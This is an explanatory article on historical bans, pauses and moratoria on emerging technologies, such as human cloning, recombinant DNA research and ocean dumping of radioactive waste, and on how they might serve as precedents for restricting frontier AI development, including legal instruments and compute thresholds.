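# Past Bans on Emerging Technologies as Precedents for Restricting AI Development

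## What is a technology ban, and how can it be a precedent?

A technology ban is a rule that forbids people to research, build, sell or use a technology. Governments have banned the cloning of human babies and laser weapons that blind soldiers, and some have banned genetically modified crops. Scientists have suspended their own experiments, and funding agencies have stopped paying for certain studies of dangerous viruses. Many of these decisions were made before anyone could be confident about how harmful the technology would be. The harms of advanced AI are similarly uncertain now, and people who want to restrict it often cite the older cases as precedents. Their critics reply that AI is too useful and too easy to copy for the comparison to hold.

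### Bans, pauses and restraint

In everyday speech, "ban" can refer to several different arrangements. A ban in the strict sense is a prohibition, which has no planned end date. A moratorium, or pause, suspends an activity until a set date or until stated conditions are met. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) places the moratorium between consent and prohibition. A moratorium may be followed by a permanent ban, or the activity may resume, with or without new controls.

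Herzog and Parson, two legal scholars, compared twelve historical moratoria to judge proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering, the deliberate large-scale modification of the climate. They sort the twelve by whether the purpose was to manage a risk, fight over a principle, or bargain. In their account, anyone who drafts a moratorium has to settle which activities stop, who adopts the pause, whom it binds, and what ends it. This termination condition can be a date, a procedure such as a majority vote at an annual meeting, or an event such as warming beyond 2.5 degrees.

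A moratorium can be legally binding or voluntary. A University of Nottingham blog post gives Israel's statutory moratorium on human reproductive cloning as a binding example and British insurers' agreement not to use the results of genetic tests as a voluntary one. A group that adopts a voluntary moratorium often has only moral pressure to make its members comply. In a de facto moratorium, officials withhold approvals or funders withhold money, and the activity stops without an announcement or a rule against it. European governments stopped new genetically modified crops this way at the end of the 1990s.

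Mixing up these terms causes trouble. According to The Hastings Center, eighteen scientists and ethicists called in 2019 for a global moratorium on clinical uses of heritable gene editing, which alters the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos so that later generations inherit the change. Over thirty countries already prohibited such uses. An article in Medical Xpress (2019) warned that a moratorium might suggest that the practice had been legal until then, or that some national bans would expire in five years.

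People also remember nonbinding measures as binding, so anyone counting precedents has to check what each one forbade. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity invited governments to consider guidance against climate-related geoengineering, with an exception for some small studies. The text is not binding, and Just Security cites it as an example of a decision that later accounts make sound stricter than it was. Herzog and Parson list it among eighteen moratorium proposals.

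Restraint, the broadest term, covers any decision not to develop or use a technology that someone could have pursued, whether or not a law required it. Much of it happens without a law. For example, the physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects this and dozens of other cases in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022).

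### Where a ban can fall

A rule can stop a technology at several points:

- **Research.** In 1974 biologists suspended certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until a conference at Asilomar in California the next year.
- **Development.** President Richard Nixon ended American work on offensive biological weapons in 1969.
- **Production.** Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, states phased out the manufacture of chlorofluorocarbons, coolants that damage the ozone layer.
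- **Sale.** The United States restricted exports of strong encryption products for much of the 1990s.
- **Use.** The 2019 gene-editing proposal covered clinical use and left laboratory research alone.
- **A key input.** Nuclear non-proliferation depends heavily on control of uranium and plutonium, without which nobody can build a bomb.

Some of these points are much easier to watch than others. In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compared the governance of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concluded that effective regimes mostly control physical things. Nuclear secrets can't be taken back once they leak, and a determined country can redo the research, but inspectors can still count fissile material. Encryption required no comparable material that governments could control. Export limits very likely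 slowed its global spread, but the users who most worried security agencies could still get it.

AI has parts of both sorts. Developers train a modern AI model by using software to adjust an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model predicts text or performs tasks well. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used in training, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, so training a model with a trillion weights on ten trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers can work out this figure before they start training, so it is convenient for lawmakers to use in setting a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a rule applies.

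Training on this scale takes many thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months in large data centers. Only a handful of companies can afford it, and they produce the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. A rule could restrict research into training methods, the training run, the release of weights, particular uses, or the chips. Only the chips and data centers resemble uranium. The weights are more like encryption software, because once someone steals or carelessly publishes them, they can spread beyond recall within hours.

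Recursive self-improvement comes up constantly in the recent debate. Developers already use AI to help with AI research, and they may soon automate most of it. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes the end point as models that build their own successors without relying on human adjustments. The fear is that capabilities would then grow faster than people could test or control them. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of frontier companies wrote that the leading firms believe they could be close to automating AI research.

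### Three senses of "precedent"

In law, a precedent is a decision that binds or guides later ones. For example, judges hearing a company's challenge to a limit on AI training could reason from an earlier ruling on whether a legislature may forbid a line of biological research. Past bans offer little legal precedent beyond such rulings, because a treaty binds only the states that joined it, on the subject it covers, and no cloning statute or laser weapons protocol applies to a data center. Legal precedent can help show that a government has the power to impose a restriction, but not whether the restriction would work.

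Politicians and treaty drafters use "precedent" more loosely, to mean a model to copy. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested an international body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites. Such a model has a track record, including faults. Vermeer notes that Atoms for Peace, the American program that spread civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s, probably sped up the proliferation of weapons even as it produced many parts of today's non-proliferation system. He thinks the nuclear model could suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but cheap, he looks to genetic engineering instead. Drafters of AI agreements can therefore take a design and some warnings from a political model, but they cannot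 conclude from it that the design will work for a technology with different physical properties.

In the third sense, a precedent is a past case that proves restraint is possible at all. This is the smallest claim, and it may matter most in the AI debate. Martin describes a "collective fatalism" in the AI industry, the belief that somebody will eventually invent any technology that is possible, so an indefinite pause is impractical. A single real counterexample would refute the strong version of that belief, and Maas offers many. States abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they undertook or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust".

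Sceptics can answer that the abandoned technologies were never much good, and in some of Maas's cases the people who cancelled them did think so. Maas replies that observers accept this explanation too readily, because people remember failures of arms control better than weapons that were never built. Both points seem right, and they have to be argued case by case. But even a long list of genuine cases would not show how often restraint succeeds or whether it could succeed with AI. Maas concedes in Verfassungsblog that the history offers no "blueprint". Several conditions that made past technologies easier to abandon, such as a long wait before the first profitable product, are absent or weaker in AI.

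### From relinquishment to the pause letter

The argument over whether to apply these precedents to intelligent machines is older than the current AI industry. In April 2000, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* in *Wired*, an essay about the dangers of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He included machines of human-level intelligence, which he thought were possible by 2030. Joy (2000) worried most about self-replication, because a bomb explodes only once, but an engineered organism or a robot that copies itself can get out of control. He also thought that individuals and small groups would be able to cause mass destruction with knowledge alone, without large facilities or rare materials.

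Joy settled on what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He had rejected two alternatives. He thought escape into space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow those who left. He also thought defensive shields would be at least as dangerous as the things they guarded against.

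Joy's precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons. He used it to show that giving up a technology was possible, and as reasoning to copy. The reasoning was that the weapons would take enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could then easily duplicate them, so the United States was safer if it never developed them. Joy saw that this would be difficult to extend to commercial technology, because compliance is harder to verify when forbidden work resembles permitted work. Nuclear weapons programs had been reasonably separable from civilian ones, and bomb tests gave off radioactivity that others could measure. But corporations were developing the new technologies for ordinary customers, and inspectors would need access to trade secrets. His precedent offered little guidance on inspections, since the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate.

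Joy's description only partly fits frontier AI. He was right that companies would build it and that civilian and military work would be hard to tell apart. But training a frontier model takes large facilities and scarce equipment, so regulators have more they can control than he expected. Running or copying a finished model is closer to what he feared.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied within months. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that the developments were inevitable and that the proper response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. The two positions have changed little since.

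The situation changed on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with technological risk, asked for a specific halt. It published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The signatories, eventually more than 31,000, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not pause quickly.

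The letter's proposal was incomplete by the standards that Herzog and Parson set out. Its scope depended on the word "powerful", but the letter included no way to measure power. OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4, so a rival could not have known exactly what the limit was. The pause was to be "public and verifiable", but the letter included no method of verification. It set a minimum of six months and did not specify what would happen if the protocols were not ready by then.

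The letter's use of precedent was equally brief. The signatories wrote that society had paused other dangerous technologies, and a footnote named human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research (experiments that can make viruses more dangerous) and eugenics. These examples were meant to show that a pause is possible, but the letter didn't explain how those halts came about or how well they held. Eugenics is an odd example, since governments practiced it for decades before they gave it up. Another footnote claimed "ample legal precedent" for requiring that systems be safe beyond a reasonable doubt, and cited the AI principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Those principles are not binding, and their standard is only that AI pose no "unreasonable" safety risk, which is a much lower bar.

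The AI laboratories did not observe the pause. Google announced in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and in July Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched his own AI company. No government intervened. The biologists of 1974 had also relied on a voluntary request, and laboratories everywhere complied, so the lack of legal force cannot fully explain why the AI laboratories did not. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a broader demand, a "prohibition" on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Because the prohibition would end once those conditions were met, it is strictly a moratorium, though it could last indefinitely.

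On 30 November 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for limits on AI within hours of one another, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. A similar round of appeals eleven weeks earlier had produced no new laws. The leaders mostly want a slower pace under shared rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes speed limits set by law but still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

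## How does a controversy turn into a ban?

New technologies often cause alarm but are rarely banned. The cases that get furthest tend to follow a similar sequence. First, an event frightens people. Within days or months, a person or institution that can act without a legislature, usually a president, a funding agency or a scientific society, suspends the activity. Officials then ask an expert body for a report, which gives everyone a date to wait for. People next fight over exactly which activities the rule should cover. Finally, the suspension becomes a ban, is replaced by regulation, or lapses.

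Real cases skip steps or repeat them. In 1999 twelve European governments announced they would suspend approvals of genetically modified crops until stricter rules were in place, but the European Union officially maintained that there had never been a moratorium. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA work in 1974 moved on to safety guidelines. The flu researchers who stopped some experiments in 2012 resumed them a year later, before most countries had written any rules.

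### Why most alarms produce no law

The political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why officials take up some problems and ignore others. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based mostly on interviews in Washington about health and transport, he described three largely separate streams. People notice problems, specialists work out proposals (often years before anyone wants them), and elections and public moods change what politicians will support. A law becomes likely when somebody joins all three during a short period that Kingdon called a policy window. An alarm supplies only the problem, so the opportunity passes if nobody has a workable draft or politicians won't support one.

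Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or suggests worse harm to come, and that the public and officials learn about at the same time. Such events change policy mainly where an organized group is ready to use them. Engineers and earth scientists pressed for better policy after American earthquakes, but no comparable group did so after hurricanes. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 is a classic example of an event that changed policy. Congress had argued over liability for oil spills for more than a decade, so drafts already existed, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

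New technologies don't fit the idea of a focusing event well, because the alarm is usually about something that might happen and there are no victims yet. The researchers and companies involved are organized too, and they can use the same window to propose something milder. Both theories explain past laws better than they predict new ones. Still, they include two factors that mattered a great deal in the cloning case: whether anyone had a good draft law ready, and what the technology's practitioners did while the window was open.

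### Three kinds of moratorium

Herzog and Parson compared twelve moratoria, seven from diplomacy and five from biomedical research. They chose only moratoria that had taken effect and that other scholars had already written about, so the study can't show how often calls for a moratorium succeed. It is more useful for showing that moratoria with different purposes require different designs.

People adopt a risk-management moratorium to gain time when they fear that an activity could do serious harm and nobody understands the danger well or can control it. The activity is usually growing, so one laboratory achieves little by stopping alone. Outsiders can demand a pause, but the people who carry out the activity may join it or even start it. The pause has to cover the dangerous work without blocking the studies that would measure the danger. This was easy enough for recombinant DNA and flu viruses,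 where the main worry was a leak and specialists could work on containment without running the riskiest experiments. It is much harder for climate engineering, because small field trials reveal only part of what a large intervention would do. The pause should end once the assessment is finished and controls are in place, and it succeeds only if outsiders find the result credible. Outsiders largely accepted the result of the recombinant DNA pause but not that of the flu researchers' pause, and in 2014, after a series of laboratory safety lapses, the American government suspended funding for a wider set of experiments.

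Opponents who seek a principled-conflict moratorium think the activity is wrong however safe it becomes. They would prefer a ban, but they lack the votes and need allies who worry about risk. Herzog and Parson expect that insiders will never support such a moratorium. Opponents push for a wide scope and ending conditions that are hard to meet, while practitioners want a narrow scope and conditions that are easy to meet. Expert reports seldom settle the dispute. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero, pending a scientific report in 1990. Its scientists then found that some stocks could withstand limited hunting, but the anti-whaling states kept the limits at zero. People disagree about whether this was a success. Delay can do some general good if tempers cool or if scientists find a substitute, as they did when they learned to obtain stem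 cells without embryos. Among the twelve moratoria, the only pure example of a principled-conflict moratorium is the American suspension of funding for fetal and embryo research.

Bargaining moratoria look least like the usual idea of a technology ban. The parties know roughly what they want and expect to gain from a deal, but any of them could ruin it by seizing an advantage first. Mexico, for instance, feared that American companies would drain oil reservoirs that crossed the boundary in the Gulf of Mexico, while its own state company lacked the technology to drill in deep water. In 2000 the two countries agreed not to drill within 1.4 nautical miles of the boundary for ten years. They later extended the term to 2014 and used the time to negotiate shared development. Such a moratorium covers acts that are tempting or provocative, which can include safe ones. Only insiders take part. In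 all the historical cases they were states, though Herzog and Parson can imagine businesses doing the same. The moratorium should last until the parties reach their agreement, and it works if it is even-handed enough for all of them to comply.

Five of the twelve cases mix these purposes. This is a problem because an expert body may carefully answer a question about safety when the strongest opponents object for other reasons.

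### Why insiders ask to be paused

Herzog and Parson give several reasons why scientists or companies might ask to stop their own work, and more than one can be true at once. Some insiders are worried, but a worried researcher can't do much alone because competitors will carry on. A collective pause lets each of them stop without falling behind. Insiders who think the danger is exaggerated may also join if they expect alarmed outsiders to impose something worse. A pause shows that the profession is taking the matter seriously, gives it time to educate politicians, and helps it keep control of writing the rules.

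Outsiders have trouble telling whether insiders who call for restraint are worried or acting tactically, because both groups sign the same statements. This is as true of the AI executives who asked for shared limits in November 2026 as it is of biologists. Insiders' behavior during the pause is better evidence of their motives. Critics of the flu researchers noticed that a small circle had dominated the discussion and concluded that its members had mostly been justifying themselves.

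### Human cloning after Dolly

On 23 February 1997 the press reported that scientists in Scotland had cloned an adult sheep, Dolly. Their method, somatic-cell nuclear transfer, has two stages, and the distinction between them later mattered a great deal for the law. First, a technician replaces the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of an ordinary body cell, and the egg begins to develop into an embryo with the body cell's DNA. In the second stage, someone can either implant the embryo in a womb, where it may grow into a baby, or keep it in a dish and take stem cells from it for research or treatment.

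The next day, President Bill Clinton gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a new panel, ninety days to report. On 4 March he barred federal spending on the cloning of human beings. In his *Memorandum on the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings* (1997), he explained that existing limits on embryo research did not cover every agency or explicitly include embryos meant for implantation. The order ended no existing funding. Clinton acknowledged in the Associated Press report *Clinton bars federal research on human cloning* that the government was not funding any such work. He also asked privately funded researchers to hold off voluntarily. The Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO), a trade association, agreed at once and urged him to oppose hasty laws that might accidentally restrict useful research.

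In June, *Recommendations of the Commission* (National Bioethics Advisory Commission, 1997) called any attempt to create a child by nuclear transfer morally unacceptable "at this time" because the technique was not safe. Lisa Seachrist noted in BioWorld that it had taken 276 attempts to produce one apparently healthy sheep. The commission's members could not agree on the deeper objections, such as the effect on a child's sense of individuality, and left those to further public debate. They proposed a federal ban on attempts to create a child this way, with a sunset clause requiring Congress to review it after three to five years, and asked legislators to draft it so that research on cells and animals could continue.

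In Herzog and Parson's terms, this was a risk-management answer to a dispute largely about principle. Critics objected immediately. Pat Mooney of RAFI, the advocacy group now called ETC Group, complained that the commission had reduced a broad moral debate to a question of safety. The commission's plan still allowed laboratories to make cloned embryos as long as nobody implanted them.

On 9 June, Clinton sent Congress a bill along the lines the commission had recommended. According to his *Message to the Congress Transmitting Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation* (1997), the bill would have prohibited attempts to create a human being by nuclear transfer, protected the cloning of cells, tissues and animals, and required a new review in the fifth year. By the following January, no member of Congress had sponsored it.

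Scientific societies meanwhile adopted their own five-year moratoria. The Society for Developmental Biology's moratorium covered only the complete act of cloning a person, from the transfer of the nucleus to implantation for birth. A federation of biological societies with more than 52,000 members adopted the same definition in September and warned legislators against imprecise language. The members gave up little by making these pledges, since they had no wish to clone people, and the pledges could not bind anyone who did. Just Security raises a similar objection to a moratorium on solar climate engineering, which might constrain only those who already meant to behave responsibly.

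In January 1998 Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist, announced that he intended to clone a human being before Congress prohibited it. Clinton renewed his call for a law, and legislators introduced many new bills. BIO's president, Carl Feldbaum, responded on 13 January by writing to the health secretary to propose that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses drugs, claim authority over cloning attempts and block them. He told Seachrist that this would give "a bit of breathing room" before Congress got started. Within a week an FDA official said that the agency had this authority. According to BioCentury's *Human Cloning* (1998), that might reduce the pressure on Congress to act.

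### A bill that was too broad

In early February, Senator Christopher Bond and several colleagues introduced a bill, S. 1601. The majority leader let it skip committee hearings and go directly to the Senate floor, as Seachrist reported. Dianne Feinstein began a filibuster, a prolonged debate that sixty of the hundred senators must vote to end. She and Edward Kennedy had a rival bill, *The Prohibition on Cloning of Human Being Act of 1998*, which would have imposed a ten-year ban on attempts to clone a human being (Congressional Record, 1998).

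The bills differed over which stage of cloning would be a crime. Feinstein and Kennedy's bill would have punished implanting a cloned embryo. S. 1601 would have made it a crime, with a ten-year prison sentence, to produce a human embryo by nuclear transfer for any purpose, and it had no expiry date. The Biotechnology Industry Organization (1998) listed what S. 1601 would ban, including stem cells grown to match a particular patient and a treatment for women with faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce energy. In that treatment, doctors move the nucleus of a fertilized egg into a healthy donor egg, and the resulting child is not a copy of anyone.

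BIO had an obvious interest in making the bill look clumsy, but Joel Brind, a biologist who wrote to Bond in favor of the bill, agreed with BIO's main point. He thought the bill would ban more than cloning and put real restrictions on stem cell research, and that it should do both.

The floor debate of 11 February, printed in the *Human Cloning Prohibition Act* (Congressional Record, 1998), shows how wide opposition to the bill had become. Twenty-seven Nobel laureates and 71 patient groups and scientific organizations had asked the Senate not to pass it. Connie Mack, whose parents and brother had died of cancer, and Strom Thurmond, whose daughter had diabetes, were Republicans who condemned human cloning but opposed taking up the bill. Orrin Hatch, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, pointed out that the bill defined neither "embryo" nor "somatic cell". Feinstein and the Republican William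 Roth argued that there was no hurry because the FDA had already claimed jurisdiction, and Feinstein also cited the scientists' moratorium. The early suspensions had given Feldbaum his breathing room by calming the alarm that might otherwise have led to a law.

Hardly anyone in the Senate defended human cloning, yet a filibuster blocked a bill to ban it. The motion to end the filibuster got 42 votes, 18 fewer than it needed, with 54 against. Seachrist reported that Feldbaum called the result "a substantial victory".

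Bond's argument for a broad ban was better than the bill's drafting. He said that because fertility clinics routinely implant embryos, the government could never ensure that nobody implanted cloned ones once laboratories were producing them. A ban on producing them would be easier to enforce. He and his allies also thought it wrong to create human embryos for research and then destroy them, as they expected laboratories to do under Feinstein's bill. Brind called a law of that sort worse than no law at all. More careful definitions could have exempted the mitochondrial treatment, but they would not have settled this disagreement.

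The breadth of S. 1601 explains how it lost, but a narrow bill might well have failed too. Feinstein's narrower bill never came to a vote. In 2001 the House of Representatives passed a ban on both reproductive and research cloning, but the Senate did not vote on it, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003*. The next year all 17 members of the President's Council on Bioethics favored a ban on cloning to produce children, according to The Scientist's *US council*. On research cloning, ten members favored a four-year moratorium and seven favored allowing it under regulation. Each camp seems to have preferred no law at all to the one the other camp wanted.

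A rule can also be too narrow. Hatch had asked whether Congress should ban a technique or its results. Clinton's bill named one technique, so it would not have covered a clone made another way, such as by splitting an early embryo. Britain ran into this problem in 2001. Its 1990 law on embryo research defined an embryo by reference to fertilization, which nuclear transfer does not involve, so a judge ruled that the law did not cover cloned embryos. Within three weeks, Parliament passed an emergency ban on implanting them, and higher courts later reversed the ruling. Herzog and Parson see a general dilemma here, because a broad rule stops valuable research, while a very specific one may work only until the techniques change and then be little more than paperwork.

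### Where cloning law stands now

The United States still has no federal statute against cloning a human being, and Clinton's funding order does not cover privately funded work. The main federal barrier is the FDA's claim, set out in its *Letter about Human Cloning* (October 1998), that anyone who wants to clone a human being must apply as if to test a new drug. The FDA would not let the work proceed while major safety questions remained open. Nobody had challenged the claim by 2016, according to Herzog and Parson. But it is weaker than a ban because it rests on safety, so the agency would need another reason to refuse if cloning became safe. Researchers in Shanghai cloned two macaque monkeys by nuclear transfer in 2018, although most of their attempts failed.

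Several states have gone further than Congress. California adopted a five-year moratorium in 1997 and replaced it with a permanent ban in 2002.

Abroad, the Council of Europe opened a protocol for signature in 1998 that prohibits creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. It defines the offense by the result, which makes it harder to evade with a new technique. Each state decides what counts as a "human being", so governments that disagree about embryo research can all accept the protocol. It binds only the states that ratify it. At the United Nations, France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001. Almost every government shared the aim, but the talks broke down over the same question as in the Senate, because a group that included the United States would accept only a treaty that also banned research cloning. In 2005 the General Assembly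 settled for a nonbinding declaration against all forms of human cloning that are incompatible with human dignity, and 34 states voted against it.

Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human. Laws against cloning are only part of the reason, because the technique has remained dangerous and few people have wanted to use it. Herzog and Parson suspected that the controversy had stayed quiet because research was slow, and that faster progress would revive it.

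### A moratorium that hardened

The dumping of radioactive waste at sea ended very differently. A 1972 treaty, the London Convention, had stopped countries from dumping the most dangerous waste, but several went on sinking low-level waste because it was expensive to process on land. Most scientists thought the risk was minimal. Greenpeace started a campaign against all such dumping in 1978 and won over Spain, the Nordic states and several Pacific island states, none of which dumped waste themselves. In 1983 the treaty's members adopted a voluntary moratorium until experts could report two years later.

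The experts reached no conclusion, so the members extended the moratorium indefinitely and appointed another panel. That panel worked for six years and found no evidence of significant harm, but by then most governments had moved against dumping. Britain had planned to continue but dropped the plan when its seafarers' union refused to handle the waste. Japan and the United States, which had been lukewarm or opposed, now supported a permanent ban. In 1993 a report disclosed that the Soviet Union had routinely dumped waste despite official denials, and that October Russia openly dumped hundreds of tons more in the Sea of Japan. In response to protests, its environment minister said that the moratorium was voluntary and that Russia had never joined it. At their meeting that year, the treaty's members prohibited dumping any radioactive waste. Five countries abstained and none voted against.

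The scientific case against dumping was weaker than the safety case against cloning, so evidence of harm can't explain why only dumping got a worldwide ban. Scope probably explains more. The members could prohibit dumping all radioactive waste without taking away anything that patients or researchers wanted, and the dumping states had another, more expensive way to dispose of it. The moratorium on dumping also applied to an established practice and changed what counted as normal, which Herzog and Parson think helped shift the politics, whereas the cloning moratoria suspended something nobody was yet doing. Russia first said it would continue dumping, but changed its plans after Japan promised aid for a waste-processing plant in eastern Russia, and withdrew its formal objection to the ban in 2005.

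## What legal instruments have been used?

The two Senate cloning bills of 1998 differed mostly over which act would be a crime. Besides the forbidden act or object, the drafters of a ban have to settle which people or states it binds, the threshold at which it applies, the exceptions, the body that enforces it, the penalty, and any condition for ending it.

Florida's 2025 law against altering the weather or climate forbids anyone to release substances into the air over the state "for the express purpose" of affecting temperature, weather, climate or sunlight (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research*). The law sets no minimum quantity. Its purpose requirement excludes airliners, which release far more than any experimenter but not in order to change the weather or climate. An offense is a third-degree felony with a fine of up to $100,000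 (Hester and Segall 2026, *The Case Against Blanket Bans*). Because the law has no termination condition, it is a prohibition in the strict sense.

Exceptions often protect an existing trade. In 2026, both houses of the Louisiana Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 189* to amend that state's similar ban. The bill exempts fire retardants, seeds, fertilizers and pesticides if pilots release them less than a thousand feet above the ground.

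Proposed AI agreements tend to restrict development by the amount of computation used rather than by its purpose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²², whatever the developer's purpose. Inspectors can check computation more easily than motive, but any threshold will catch some harmless work and may miss dangerous work as methods improve.

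### Domestic instruments

A government that wants to stop an activity at home has roughly six tools.

| Instrument | How fast | Whom it misses | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal statute | Usually months or years, though Britain passed its emergency cloning ban in under three weeks | People outside the country or state | Repeal, or a court ruling that the statute is unconstitutional |
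| Funding condition | A day by presidential order, up to a year as part of a budget | Anyone with other money | A new order, or a budget without the condition |
| Licence requirement | Years to set up, after which the agency can simply refuse | Work that falls outside the legal definition | The agency grants licences |
| Permit freeze | At once, and without an announcement | Activities that need no permit | Officials resume approvals, or a court orders them to decide |
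| Agency order | Days to months | Anything beyond the agency's existing powers | The agency withdraws it, or a court overturns it |
| Court injunction | Days to weeks once somebody sues | Usually anyone who is not part of the case | An appeal, a settlement or a final judgment |

Most legal instruments that can be adopted quickly rely on existing powers. The next president, agency head or judge can often reverse these measures just as quickly, whereas repealing a statute takes the same majorities as passing one.

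A single opponent can halt work on a new technology by persuading a judge to issue an injunction. In May 1984 Judge John Sirica stopped University of California scientists from spraying a potato field with bacteria that they had altered to protect plants from frost. The activist Jeremy Rifkin had sued, and Sirica agreed with him that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had approved the test without properly studying its environmental effects. Sirica did not rule that the technology itself was unacceptable. Regulators eventually completed the missing environmental study, and the scientists sprayed their potatoes in 1987.

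### Dickey-Wicker, a ban on spending

The longest-lasting American restriction on embryo research is a short provision in a spending law. In 1994 an NIH panel recommended federal funding for some research on human embryos. President Clinton ruled out federal funding for creating embryos for research, but many in Congress wanted to go further. Republican representatives Jay Dickey and Roger Wicker attached a condition, known as a rider, to a spending bill that Clinton signed in January 1996.

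The rider bars the federal health department from paying for the creation of human embryos for research, or for research that destroys embryos, discards them, or knowingly exposes them to more risk than federal rules allow for a fetus in the womb. The definition of an embryo includes those made by cloning "or any other means", so it doesn't have the gap that a judge found in Britain's law in 2001. The rider binds only people who spend the department's money, and the main penalty is the loss of that money. It expires with each annual budget, so Congress has had to renew it every year. Both chambers kept it in their bills for fiscal year 2026, according to ERLC's *FY2026 Appropriations Section by Section* (2025), a guide by the Southern Baptist Convention's policy arm, which supports the rider.

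Private research remained legal and produced the most important result. In November 1998 James Thomson, a biologist at the University of Wisconsin, announced that he had isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any tissue in the body. Geron, a biotechnology company, helped pay for the work, which Thomson did in a separate laboratory so that no federal money would support it.

Two months later the health department's chief lawyer, Harriet Rabb, concluded that stem cells are not embryos, so the government could fund research on the cells as long as somebody else had paid to destroy the embryo. President George W. Bush accepted that reading in 2001 but limited funding to cell lines that already existed, and President Barack Obama removed that limit in 2009. The rider's wording hardly changed through these shifts in policy. In August 2010 a federal judge, Royce Lamberth, decided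 that Rabb's distinction was wrong and halted the funding. An appeals court suspended his order within three weeks and overturned it the next year.

The Dickey-Wicker rider failed to stop embryo research. California's voters approved $3 billion in state bonds for stem cell research in 2004, partly to get around the federal limits. Critics also point out that the most contested work went on with less supervision, because federal oversight comes with federal money. But many of the rider's supporters mainly wanted to keep taxpayers from paying for the destruction of embryos, and it has largely done that. It has also been politically durable, probably because it lets both sides avoid a vote on prohibition.

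A funding condition can restrict private work if Congress applies it to a regulator that must review the work first. In December 2015, Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from spending money to review applications for trials that involve embryos with deliberately altered, heritable DNA. Nobody may lawfully run such a trial without the agency's review, so the rider amounts to a nationwide moratorium that also covers private clinics. Congress has kept renewing it.

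Legislators still try to restrict research through funding. In June 2026, a House committee approved a bill that would stop NIH from supporting some painful research on dogs and cats. The bill has three exceptions, including one for research that NIH itself determines has no viable alternative (Cobb 2026, *Animal Research Restrictions in House FY 2027 Labor-HHS Appropriation Bill*). If NIH opposed the ban, it could use that exception often.

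### International instruments

A treaty binds only states that consent to it, usually by signing and then ratifying it, and it takes effect only after enough states have ratified it. States can generally withdraw later, though the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, requires them to give three months' notice and state their reasons.

Negotiators who can't yet agree on details often begin with a framework treaty, which sets general duties and a schedule of meetings, and add specific limits later in a protocol. Governments did this for the ozone layer, with a framework in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987. To keep up with science, the protocol's members can tighten the limits on a chemical they already control. They can do this by vote as a last resort, and the result binds even those who voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each state must ratify.

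A treaty's members can also adopt a decision at their regular meeting. This is much faster, because nobody has to ratify it, but most such decisions are not legally binding. Agreement can still be hard to reach. The members of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) have never agreed on a voting rule for matters of substance, so they work by consensus, and one government can block a text. At their 2024 meeting in Colombia, Saudi Arabia's objection alone removed a paragraph on geoengineering, according to ETC Group (2024), which campaigns against the technology. Delegates then began leaving to catch flights, and Climate Focus' *COP-16 Client Brief* (2024) reports that attendance fell below the two-thirds needed to decide anything. At the next meeting, in Armenia in October 2026, members reached agreement, and the president adopted the final texts once nobody objected. But Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's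 *CBD-COP17* (2026) reports that they lost passages on harmful subsidies and on reforming the financial system in the compromises.

A declaration is weaker still because it records governments' views without obliging them to act on those views. The UN General Assembly's 2005 declaration on human cloning is an example.

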